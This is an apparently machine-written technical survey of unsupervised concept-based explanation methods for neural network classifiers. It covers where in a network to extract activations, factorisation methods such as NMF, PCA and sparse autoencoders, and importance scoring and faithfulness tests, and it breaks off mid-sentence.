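# Unsupervised concept-based explanations of neural network classifiers: choosing the layer and extraction site

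## Concept-based explanations and the places in a network they can be taken from

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or paragraphs, into a fixed set of classes. It first computes a series of intermediate vectors called activations, and a final linear map turns the last of them into one score, or logit, per class. The individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Concept-based explanations describe activations in human terms. The analyst looks for directions in the space of activations that recur across many inputs, attaches a description to each ("snow", "legal vocabulary"), and estimates how much each one moves the classifier towards its answer. Activations can be taken from many places in a network, and the concepts an analyst finds depend on the place.

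### What a concept adds to a heatmap

The more common kind of explanation is the attribution method, which usually produces a heatmap: it colours each pixel or word by how much it affected the output. A heatmap gives a location and leaves the user to guess what it was about that location that mattered. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet50, a standard convolutional image classifier, labelled it "shovel". The heatmap marks some regions of the picture, which is little help, since nothing in those regions looks like a shovel. The concept explanation picks out "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway. With those two the mistake makes sense. (The names are the researchers' own reading of the image patches that express each concept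 most strongly.)

Some experimental evidence supports the complaint about heatmaps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to test whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers used heatmaps to rate how much the picture and the caption mattered to each network. Their ratings were correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

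*CRAFT* compares concepts with heatmaps more directly. Participants studied a classifier's predictions along with explanations, then predicted its output on new images. On a husky-versus-wolf task designed around a bias in the classifier, participants without explanations scored 56–66% across three sessions, compared with 78–86% for those shown the best heatmaps and 91–97% for those shown concepts with their locations. On a second task, classifying leaves, concepts beat the best heatmaps only narrowly. On a third, telling two species of fox apart, no method clearly helped, and people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation. So concepts can carry information that heatmaps lack, but we can't assume they always do.

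The standard text example is predicting someone's occupation from a short biography. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the task, imagines a registered nurse called Nancy Lee. The classifier gets her biography without the sentence that states her job. The remaining text says that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. A heatmap over these words might highlight "She", but it would not show whether the classifier responds to gendered words in general, or how much they matter across thousands of biographies.

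Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, addressed that kind of question for RoBERTa, a transformer text model, after training it to distinguish 28 occupations. They broke its final activations into 20 concepts. One concept gathered explicit gender words such as "she" and "his", with an importance of 5% for the occupation prediction. Another gathered the language of professors' biographies and scored 33%. They also trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the same activations, and there the gender-word concept scored 32% and the professor concept 12%. The activations therefore contained gender information, but the occupation classifier relied little on the gender-word concept. That classifier may still be gender-biased, because a further concept, which mixed gender with professions that skew male or female, such as dietitian and software engineer, mattered to both predictions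 (16% for gender, 12% for occupation).

### Supervised and unsupervised concepts

There are two ways to get a concept. In the supervised approach, the user chooses the concept in advance and supplies examples of it. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced. To test whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, the analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at a chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the separating boundary is the concept vector for "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures whose zebra logit would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction. A few dozen examples can be enough, and for one class the researchers used 30 pictures per concept.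 Because even a random set of photographs yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random sets, and discarded concepts whose scores were not consistently different from chance.

Supervised concepts already have names, which makes them good for testing a specific suspicion, but they cover only what the analyst thought to ask about. Someone puzzled by the astronaut photograph, for example, would probably not have prepared a set of ski pants images.

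Unsupervised methods find the directions first and leave naming them for later. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) did this for images with ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters their activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for text classifiers, using the last layer. These methods don't require anyone to guess the concepts beforehand, but the concepts they find may not be nameable. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, a software library for explaining language models, point out that an unintelligible concept can result from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad label, and that there is no way to tell which.

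### Splitting the classifier in two

Unsupervised methods share a common structure, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, set out formally. Cut the classifier $f$ at some intermediate point. Call everything before the cut $h$ and everything after it $g$, so that

$$f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

The first part turns an input $x$ into an activation $a = h(x)$, a vector of $p$ numbers, and the second part turns the activation into logits. (*CRAFT* swaps the letters for the two parts.) The explanation then takes four steps.

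1. **Collect activations.** Run $n$ inputs through $h$ and stack the results into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The choice of inputs matters. *CRAFT* uses the images that the classifier assigned to a class, including the ones it got wrong, because the point is to explain the classifier and not the human labels.
2. **Learn concepts.** Approximate the matrix as $A \approx UV^\top$. Each of the $k$ columns of $V$ is a concept vector, and together they form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ holds the concept coefficients for one input, meaning how strongly each concept is present in it. Methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders differ in the constraints they put on $U$ and $V$.
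3. **Label the concepts.** Look at the inputs on which a concept is strongest and describe what they share.
4. **Score their importance.** Change a concept's coefficients, rebuild the activations, run them through $g$ and see how far the logits move. Some methods use gradients as a shortcut.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) labels each concept with the five words that activate it most. The labels for 20 concepts from a biography classifier included "attorneys, attorney, lawyers, lawyer, counsel" and "nurses, nurse, nursing, emergency, obstetrics". Another was "faith, elizabeth, henry, kelly, london", which does not suggest any obvious idea.

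An analyst can label concepts without using $g$, the second half of the network. The concepts may therefore reconstruct the activations well and have clear names even if $g$ does not use them. This makes it important to distinguish interpretability from faithfulness. An explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. A major concern for the whole approach, according to *CRAFT*, is that a concept can make sense to a person without being one the model uses.

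*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of extracting concepts from the same biography classifier. For the class "dentist", with physician and surgeon as the alternatives, a sparse autoencoder gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", counting in favour of the class. Singular value decomposition, an older factorisation method, gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", counting against it. The first list is closer to what people would expect, but the classifier could also treat academic vocabulary as evidence against dentistry, and the lists alone don't show whether it does. Language models asked to predict the classifier's outputs got the same average score (0.712) with either explanation. This is weak evidence that the explanations are equally good, because the language models seem to have mostly solved the classification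 task themselves.

### The available sites

The four steps don't specify where in the network to take the activations from. The analyst decomposes the activations at a chosen point, called the extraction site, which is defined by its depth in the network, the component, and the position in the image or text.

A convolutional network consists of a stack of blocks, each of which outputs a grid with one vector for each region of the image. For an image of the usual size, the last block of a ResNet50 outputs a 7-by-7 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each. Global average pooling averages these 49 vectors into one, which enters the classification head, the final linear map. The activations entering the head are the penultimate layer, though many papers call them "the last layer". An analyst can take the output of any block, either before or after pooling. Fel and colleagues contrast two methods,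 ICE and CRAFT, that differ in this choice. ICE factorises the grid before pooling, so its concepts come with a location. CRAFT factorises after pooling, which discards location, but it feeds in crops of each image so that the concepts can still pick up local detail.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token it maintains a vector called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory: each component reads from it and adds its result back, without overwriting what is already there. One block performs two such additions:

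$$b = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

$$h' = b + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(b))$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the block, not the function $h$ in the split above. $\text{Norm}$ rescales each vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. Leaving out constant terms, it computes $\text{MLP}(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa, apply $\text{Norm}$ after each addition instead, so each step also rescales the residual stream.

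| Site in a transformer | Vector | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $h$, $b$ or $h'$ | The running total of everything earlier components have added at that token |
| Attention output | $\text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h))$ | What one attention component adds, mostly drawn from other tokens |
| MLP hidden units | $\sigma(W_1\,\text{Norm}(b))$ | The MLP's internal values, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions |
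| MLP output | $\text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(b))$ | What one MLP adds to the stream |
| Input to the head | One vector per text or image | The summary from which the head computes the logits |

The input to the head is the transformer's penultimate layer, and the model determines which tokens it is taken from. Some models average over all tokens. According to *TaCo* (Jourdan and colleagues), BERT-style encoders use a special classification token, T5 (an encoder-decoder model) uses the end-of-sequence token, and decoders such as Llama use the position of the first predicted token.

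The formula $f(x) = g(h(x))$ applies at only some of these sites, because it requires that everything the rest of the network uses passes through the chosen point. The input to the head satisfies this, and so does the residual stream between two blocks, as long as it is taken at every token. An MLP output does not, because the next block receives the MLP output plus $b$, which bypasses the MLP. To score a concept in the MLP output, the analyst has to hold $b$ fixed and change only what the MLP added. This score measures the effect of one contribution given all the others, which is narrower than the effect of the concept on the prediction. A single token's residual stream in the middle of the network has a similar problem, because later attention components also take input from the other tokens.

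### One network, several sets of concepts

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues say that the choice of layer "will critically affect the concepts", because concepts that are distinct at one depth can merge into one at another. Supervised concepts also depend on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no two vectors from different layers have the same effect when added to the activations. For example, the vectors for "striped" at an early layer and a late layer may not be interchangeable, even if they come from the same example photographs.

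Which of these sets of concepts describes the network's behaviour depends on what the analyst wants to know, which could be at least three different things.

One aim is to explain the final decision, such as why the model classified a biography as "nurse". This favours sites close to the output. A concept from an early layer can be lost in the many computations that come before the logits, whereas at the penultimate layer $g$ is a single linear map, with no intermediate computations in which a concept could be lost.

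A different aim is to find out what information the network has. A late site can be a bad choice for this, since the network may have discarded some information by then. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect various concepts at each layer of image networks. It detected colours well at every layer, and objects better at higher layers. However, the layers where a concept is easiest to detect need not be those where it most influences the output. In the same networks, the influence of stripes on "zebra" showed up in earlier layers, while a concept for race had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output. Sawant and Krejčí point out that detecting information in an activation does not explain how the model uses it. The gender concept in the biography classifier is an example. It came from the last activations before the head, so even a concept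 found at a late site is not necessarily in use.

The third aim is to find where the network computes a concept. The residual stream is a poor guide to this because it is a running total, so a concept that appears in it after block 8 could have entered at block 2. Attention outputs and MLP outputs can show which component added the concept. But each output holds only part of what the stream contains, and a later block may cancel what an earlier one added.

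It's easy to pick a site for one of these purposes and then draw conclusions about another, or to carry over a choice from a different kind of network. *ConSim* takes its biography concepts from the penultimate layer because Fel and colleagues had suggested that layer in their work on image classifiers. Poché and colleagues list this among their limitations. They assumed that language models behave like vision models in this respect, which "might not be the case", and they mention the residual stream and the MLP layers as other sites for the same method.

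## Extracting concepts from a layer's activations

The common ways of approximating the activation matrix $A$ by $UV^\top$ are all versions of one problem, as Fel and colleagues showed. It is known as dictionary learning:

$$\min_{U,\,V}\ \|A - UV^\top\|_F^2$$

The expression is the sum of squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of its reconstruction. Many different sets of concept vectors can minimise it, because we can mix the vectors together, undo the mixing in the coefficients, and get the same product $UV^\top$. For example, the error can be just as low for "wheel" and "lettering" as for "wheel plus lettering" and "wheel minus lettering". Which pair the analyst gets depends on the constraints the method puts on $U$ and $V$.

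### Four constraints

K-means, the clustering method used in ACE, requires each row of $U$ to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each activation therefore belongs to one cluster, and the concept vector is the average of the activations in that cluster. K-means reconstructs an activation by replacing it with this average, which stays close to activations the network really produces. However, an activation that encodes both a wheel and some lettering can be assigned to only one of those concepts.

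Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be orthogonal. It picks the directions along which the activations vary most, and no other set of $k$ directions gives a lower reconstruction error. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the same calculation without first subtracting the average activation. Because PCA selects directions by variation, it can miss a concept that is present in every input. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which may matter a great deal for the class "dog" but hardly varies if every photograph shows one. PCA coefficients can also be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as the amount of a concept in an input.

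NMF requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. Concepts can then only add to each other, so they tend to behave like parts of a whole. An activation can contain several concepts at once, and the concept vectors don't have to be orthogonal.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes $U$ from $A$ with a small neural network, the encoder, and allows only a few non-zero coefficients per activation. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares three versions on image models. The original version penalises coefficients in proportion to their size, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, and JumpReLU sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero. A trained encoder computes the coefficients of a new input in one pass, whereas NMF requires solving a small optimisation problem for each new input.

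### A factorisation by hand

Suppose that a network's activations have only three numbers, and that four crops from photographs of police vans give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With two concepts, NMF can reconstruct this exactly:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

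The rows of the right-hand matrix are the concept vectors. Say that the first crop shows a wheel and the second shows police lettering. The third crop is then two parts wheel and one part lettering, because $2 \times (2,1,0) + 1 \times (0,1,2) = (4,3,2)$. Apart from rescaling or swapping the two concepts, there is no other non-negative solution. Any combination of the two vectors has the form $(2s,\ s+t,\ 2t)$, which has a negative entry as soon as $s$ or $t$ is negative. (Real activation matrices are rarely this obliging, and NMF can end up with different concepts from different starting points.)

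PCA also reconstructs the matrix exactly, but with concept vectors along $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$. The first measures overall activation, and the second measures wheel minus lettering. A person looking at example crops would have trouble naming either one.

K-means puts the first two crops in one cluster and the last two in another, with averages $(1,1,1)$ and $(3,3,3)$. The squared error is 8, while the squared entries sum to 68. The two "concepts" point in the same direction and differ only in strength, so they don't distinguish wheel from lettering. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, which introduced ICE, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) warn that clustering can return several near-copies of one concept because it groups points, not directions.

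An SAE could match the NMF solution with a simple encoder that halves the first and third numbers of each activation. But if the SAE could use only one concept per activation, it would need more than two concepts to reconstruct the last two crops exactly.

### What goes into the matrix

Each row of $A$ needs to describe something small enough to be a concept. If each row describes a whole photograph, the method can separate the wheel from the van, the road and the sky only by how they vary across photographs.

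ACE, a method from Ghorbani and colleagues, divides 50 images from each class into 15, 50 and 80 segments each, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the surroundings with grey, and records the activations at a late layer of Inception-V3, a convolutional network. K-means then groups these activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre and drops clusters that are too small or come from only a few images. The resulting concepts look coherent to people. Participants who had to spot the odd one out among six image segments were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for human-labelled concepts. But ACE can split one idea into several, as when it found wavy, calm and shiny sea as separate concepts. It also discards segments without measuring how much information is lost.

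The grey filling is also a problem because the network may respond to the grey or to the outline of the segment. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues instead use rectangular crops, resized to fill the whole input. Many networks are trained on random crops, so these should resemble their training data. ICE doesn't need to cut up the image, because each position in its unpooled grid supplies a row of $A$. This matrix does not record position, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom end up in different concepts only if the network gives them different vectors. Fel and colleagues' objection that ICE ties concepts to locations, and so counts the two patches as different concepts, therefore seems too strong.

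In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues returned to using segments but avoided filling the area around them with grey. Their method, HU-MCD, uses segments from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. It passes the outline of each segment through the classifier's layers and discards values that depend only on the part of the image outside the segment. Each concept is a subspace spanned by several directions. Forty-one participants matched highlighted regions to one of five concepts. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE, and 31% with MCD, an earlier subspace method that uses the unpooled grid. HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, masking and clustering, so we can't tell from this study which change helped.

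For text, the model has already divided the input into tokens. Poché and colleagues recommend one row per text for classifiers, taken at the classification token, and one row per token for models that generate text. With a single row per text, the concepts have no location in the text.

### One dictionary per class, or one for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a separate dictionary for each class. This keeps each problem small and all the concepts relevant to the class. However, 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes add up to 25,000 concept vectors, in a space that has only 2,048 dimensions for a ResNet50. The dictionaries also aren't linked, so "sky" in the airliner dictionary and "sky" in the hummingbird dictionary may be slightly different vectors, and the analyst has to notice that they mean the same thing.

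A shared dictionary uses activations from all the classes at once. The analyst can then compare how much the same concept matters to each class, as Jourdan and colleagues did for gender across 28 occupations. But the classes have to share a limited number of concepts. Jourdan and colleagues used 20, too few for each occupation to have its own. Leaving out a concept that matters only to a rare class also adds little to the overall error, so the method may leave it out. Sharing also changes which constraint works well. PCA misses what all dogs have in common when the data contain only dogs, but this is much less of a problem when the data include cats and lorries, because the presence of dog heads then varies. Both HU-MCD and the INTERPRETO library let the user choose between shared and per-class dictionaries.

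### Why NMF became the default

Zhang and colleagues tested how well people could recognize concepts extracted with PCA, clustering and NMF. Each of 157 participants saw images with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five. Across three combinations of network and dataset, they were right 63–81% of the time with NMF concepts, 45–79% with clusters and 38–57% with PCA. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three combinations, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one combination, the PCA group was right 38% of the time but reported 78% confidence, about the same as the NMF group reported. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, with NMF close behind and clustering last.

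The general preference for NMF comes from a 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues. They applied the three methods to the penultimate layer of three image networks and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Each cell below lists results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 |
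| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Stability score (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Distance between original and rebuilt distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
| Implausibility of rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

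To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images and compared the angles between matched concept vectors. PCA's concepts changed a lot between subsets, which is a good reason not to base explanations on them.

NMF rarely comes first on any of these measures, but Fel and colleagues recommend it because it is never far behind, while PCA does badly on stability and K-means on reconstruction. That seems a reasonable way to choose if all the measures matter. They show some concepts from an SAE but don't score it, and they compare the methods only on image classifiers. Even the lowest reconstruction error for the ResNet50, 0.54, is large, so all three methods leave out a good deal of the activations.

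The stability scores may also overstate how stable K-means is. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which studies SAEs, points out that concept vectors near the average of the data will look stable whatever the method has learned, because the angles between them are small. K-means centres are averages, and in the police van example the angle between the two centres was zero. The concern applies less strongly to NMF, whose non-negative vectors can never be more than 90 degrees apart. PCA is probably still the least stable of the three, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

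### When activations are negative

NMF approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts, so it works only at sites where activations are never negative. Many convolutional networks have such sites because they use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In ResNet50, for example, each block ends with a ReLU. In a transformer, the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs can contain negative values. The MLP hidden units are suitable if the model uses ReLU there, but many models use smoother functions that can output negative values. Setting the negative entries to zero would let NMF run, but the explanation would then describe activations that the network never produced.

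So the choice of site can rule out the method that the image research recommends. There are several replacements.

Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the concept vectors contain negative entries. The result is still easy to read, because each input has some amount of each concept. However, the weaker constraint allows more solutions. In the police van example, semi-NMF could return either the original concepts or $(3,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,3)$. Both pairs reconstruct all four crops exactly, so the reconstruction error is the same for both. But with the second pair, the crop that shows only a wheel has coefficients 0.75 and 0.25, as if it contained some of both concepts.

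Convex-NMF builds each concept vector as a weighted average of real activations, so concepts stay close to the data. In the example, it would find the right answer by choosing the first two crops. Without those crops, the best it could find would be the mixtures $(4,3,2)$ and $(2,3,4)$. It therefore works best when some inputs show a concept in nearly pure form.

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose coefficients are as statistically independent as possible. Like PCA, it accepts activations of any sign, but its coefficients can also be negative. Each concept therefore has two ends that may need separate labels, and the choice of which end is positive is arbitrary.

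SAEs usually have non-negative coefficients and can handle large dictionaries and datasets. *Archetypal SAE* describes them as a promising way to scale up concept extraction for vision. They take longer to train than smaller methods. Poché and colleagues report that small concept extractions take minutes on a consumer graphics card, while large SAEs can take hours. A more serious problem is that training the same SAE twice can produce different concepts. *Archetypal SAE* tries to fix this by anchoring the dictionary to the data, much as convex-NMF does. According to *Ablating Archetypes*, the apparent improvement is an artefact because the compared runs started with the same dictionary, so they could produce similar results without having converged. An analyst who uses an SAE should therefore train it from several independent initialisations and be suspicious of concepts that appear in only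 one run.

### Tying concepts to the prediction

Because the methods so far ignore the rest of the network, they can lose information that the head uses even when the reconstruction error is low. Suppose the head computes the police van logit as the first number of the activation minus the third. The four crops then have logits of 2, −2, 2 and −2. After K-means replaces their activations with the cluster averages, all four logits are 0. The squared error is only 12% of the total, but it lies entirely along the direction that the head uses.

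Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found the same problem in real networks. They started with images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt the activations from CRAFT's concepts, and passed them to the head. For the class "train", the network now got only 40% right. Their remedy is to add a second term to the NMF objective:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UV^\top)\big)$$

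Here $p$ is the class probabilities the head produces, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the probabilities from the rebuilt activations differ from those from the original activations. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to reconstruction. FACE updates $U$ and $V$ alternately in small steps, setting any negative entries to zero after each step.

On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, FACE had a higher reconstruction error than CRAFT (0.497 against 0.451) but a slightly lower divergence (0.220 against 0.240). The difference in divergence was much larger with MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400). FACE also did better when the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how fast accuracy fell. It scored 0.891, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE, with higher scores meaning a faster fall.

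Bhusal and colleagues present the extra term as a guarantee of faithfulness, because the total change in the class probabilities can be at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With a divergence of 0.220, that limit is about 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is fairly loose. Preserving the output also doesn't ensure that FACE finds the concepts behind it, since many different sets of 25 concepts could preserve the same predictions. The best $\lambda$ varies by dataset, and on ImageNet and the object-photograph dataset COCO, values of 1,000 or more made the concepts less faithful. Bhusal and colleagues designed FACE for convolutional networks, and they didn't test whether people understand its concepts. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair while FACE's was facial features. FACE may have discovered something real about the classifier, or its concept may be harder to interpret.

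Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, constrain the concepts with words instead. Their method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), reverses the usual order of finding concepts and then naming them:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, rates each description at each position in each image. To direct CLIP to a position, the method draws a small red circle there.
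3. These ratings become the coefficient matrix $U$, which stays fixed. LAD learns only the concept vectors $V$ that best reconstruct the classifier's unpooled activations.
4. For a new image, LAD keeps $V$ and works out the coefficients from the classifier's own activations, without CLIP.

Akash and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. The insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the most important concepts are added back.

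| Method | Activations | Extra constraint | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Unpooled | None | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | Pooled | None | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | Pooled | Match the class probabilities | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | Unpooled | Coefficients from CLIP | 0.973 | 0.902 |

When they made LAD learn its coefficients, which turns it into ordinary NMF on the same unpooled activations, its deletion score dropped from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the method towards directions the classifier uses. The result supports this for unpooled activations, but CRAFT reaches 0.808 on pooled activations without using language, so language is not the only way to get most of the benefit.

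LAD falls between supervised and unsupervised methods. Nobody has to collect examples, but it can find only concepts that the language model proposes, so it would probably have missed the astronaut's ski pants. A high deletion score shows that a direction matters to the classifier, but not that "pointy ears" is the right name for it. On photographs of skin lesions, the named concepts mostly covered the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, and the deletion score was only 0.418. Akash and colleagues attribute the low score to the classifier relying on the interior of the lesion, which the concepts barely covered.

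They also tried LAD on a vision transformer, using the image-patch tokens at a late layer. The reconstruction preserved 98% of the predictions, yet the deletion score was 0.02. The model's head takes the classification token as input, and LAD had left that token unchanged, so deleting concepts from the patches could hardly affect the prediction. The concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

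## Measuring which concepts a classifier uses and whether the explanation is faithful

A concept can help to reconstruct a network's activations and still play no part in its predictions. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. If many photographs show grass, the activations will probably contain a grass concept, and leaving it out would raise the reconstruction error. The classifier might recognise the dog just as well without the grass, but someone who sees "grass" in the list of concepts could easily assume that the classifier relies on it. Importance scores guard against this mistake, and other tests check whether the scores and the concepts match what the classifier computes.

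### Five importance scores

Let $u = (u_1, \dots, u_k)$ be the concept coefficients for one input, so that the rebuilt activation is $uV^\top$, and let $g(uV^\top)$ be the logit of the class we want to explain. Each score measures a different aspect of how this logit depends on $u_i$.

The directional derivative is how fast the logit rises as concept $i$ gets slightly stronger:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{\partial g(uV^\top)}{\partial u_i}$$

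ACE and ICE rank concepts with TCAV scores, which use only the sign of the class score's derivative along a concept vector. The derivative's size is hard to interpret. If we double the length of a concept vector, its coefficients halve and its derivative doubles, although the explanation hasn't changed. The derivative can also be large for a concept that the input doesn't contain.

Gradient times input fixes both problems by multiplying the derivative by the coefficient:

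$$\varphi_i = u_i\,\frac{\partial g(uV^\top)}{\partial u_i}$$

The score still depends on the slope at a single point, which can be unrepresentative if $g$ is curved. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline $u'$, usually all zeros, to the actual coefficients:

$$\varphi_i = (u_i - u'_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial g(zV^\top)}{\partial z_i}\right|_{z\,=\,u' + t(u-u')} dt$$

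These scores add up to the difference between the input's logit and the baseline's.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls. Writing $u_{-i}$ for the coefficients after that change,

$$\varphi_i = g(uV^\top) - g(u_{-i}V^\top).$$

CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, which comes from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis. The method multiplies every coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and observes how much the logit varies. With $M$ for the random numbers and $M_{\sim i}$ for all of them except the $i$-th,

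$$\varphi_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(g((u \odot M)V^\top)\,\big|\,M_{\sim i}\big)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g((u \odot M)V^\top)\big)}.$$

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. The index is therefore the share of the variance that involves concept $i$, alone or in combination with others.

The police van example shows how the scores differ. Its logit was the first number of the activation minus the third, and its concept vectors were $(2,1,0)$ for the wheel and $(0,1,2)$ for the lettering, so the logit equals $2u_1 - 2u_2$. The third crop has coefficients $(2,1)$ and a logit of 2. A second, hypothetical example uses a cut further from the output, where either of two concepts is enough on its own. Its logit is $u_1 + u_2$, capped at 1, and its input has coefficients $(2,2)$.

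| Score | Wheel | Lettering | Each of two sufficient concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional derivative | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

In the police van example, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same concept scores, which sum to the logit. This always happens when $g$ is linear and the baseline is zero, except that the sum leaves out any constant term in the logit. $g$ is linear at the penultimate layer, where Fel and colleagues also prove that these three methods are optimal under their tests. The Sobol index shows that the lettering matters, but not that it lowers the logit.

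In the other example, three of the scores are zero for both concepts because the logit is at its maximum, and neither changing a concept slightly nor removing one affects it. Integrated gradients divides the credit equally. The Sobol indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts. The choice of score therefore matters more at early layers, because most of the network's non-linear computation comes after them.

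Each of these scores describes one input. To describe a whole class, *ConSim* takes the highest gradient-times-input score among the texts that the classifier assigned to the class. A single number per class can hide a lot of variation, so Fel and colleagues suggest also reporting how often a concept is the most important one and how accurate the classifier is in those cases. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

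### Removing concepts and adding them back

If the importance scores are right, removing the highest-scoring concepts should affect the output most. The concept deletion test sets coefficients to zero one at a time, from the most important concept to the least, and runs the rebuilt activations through $g$ after each step. For the third police van crop, deleting the wheel first takes the logit from 2 to −2 and then to 0, while deleting the lettering first takes it from 2 to 4 and then to 0. The wheel-first curve is lower, so ranking the wheel first is better. The insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores the most important concepts first, and a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly.

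Published deletion scores are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Fel and colleagues report the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, while Bhusal and colleagues report the area above it, where higher is better. Bhusal and colleagues also track accuracy instead of the logit.

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the concepts. To check the size of the scores as well, Fel and colleagues remove random sets of concepts and calculate

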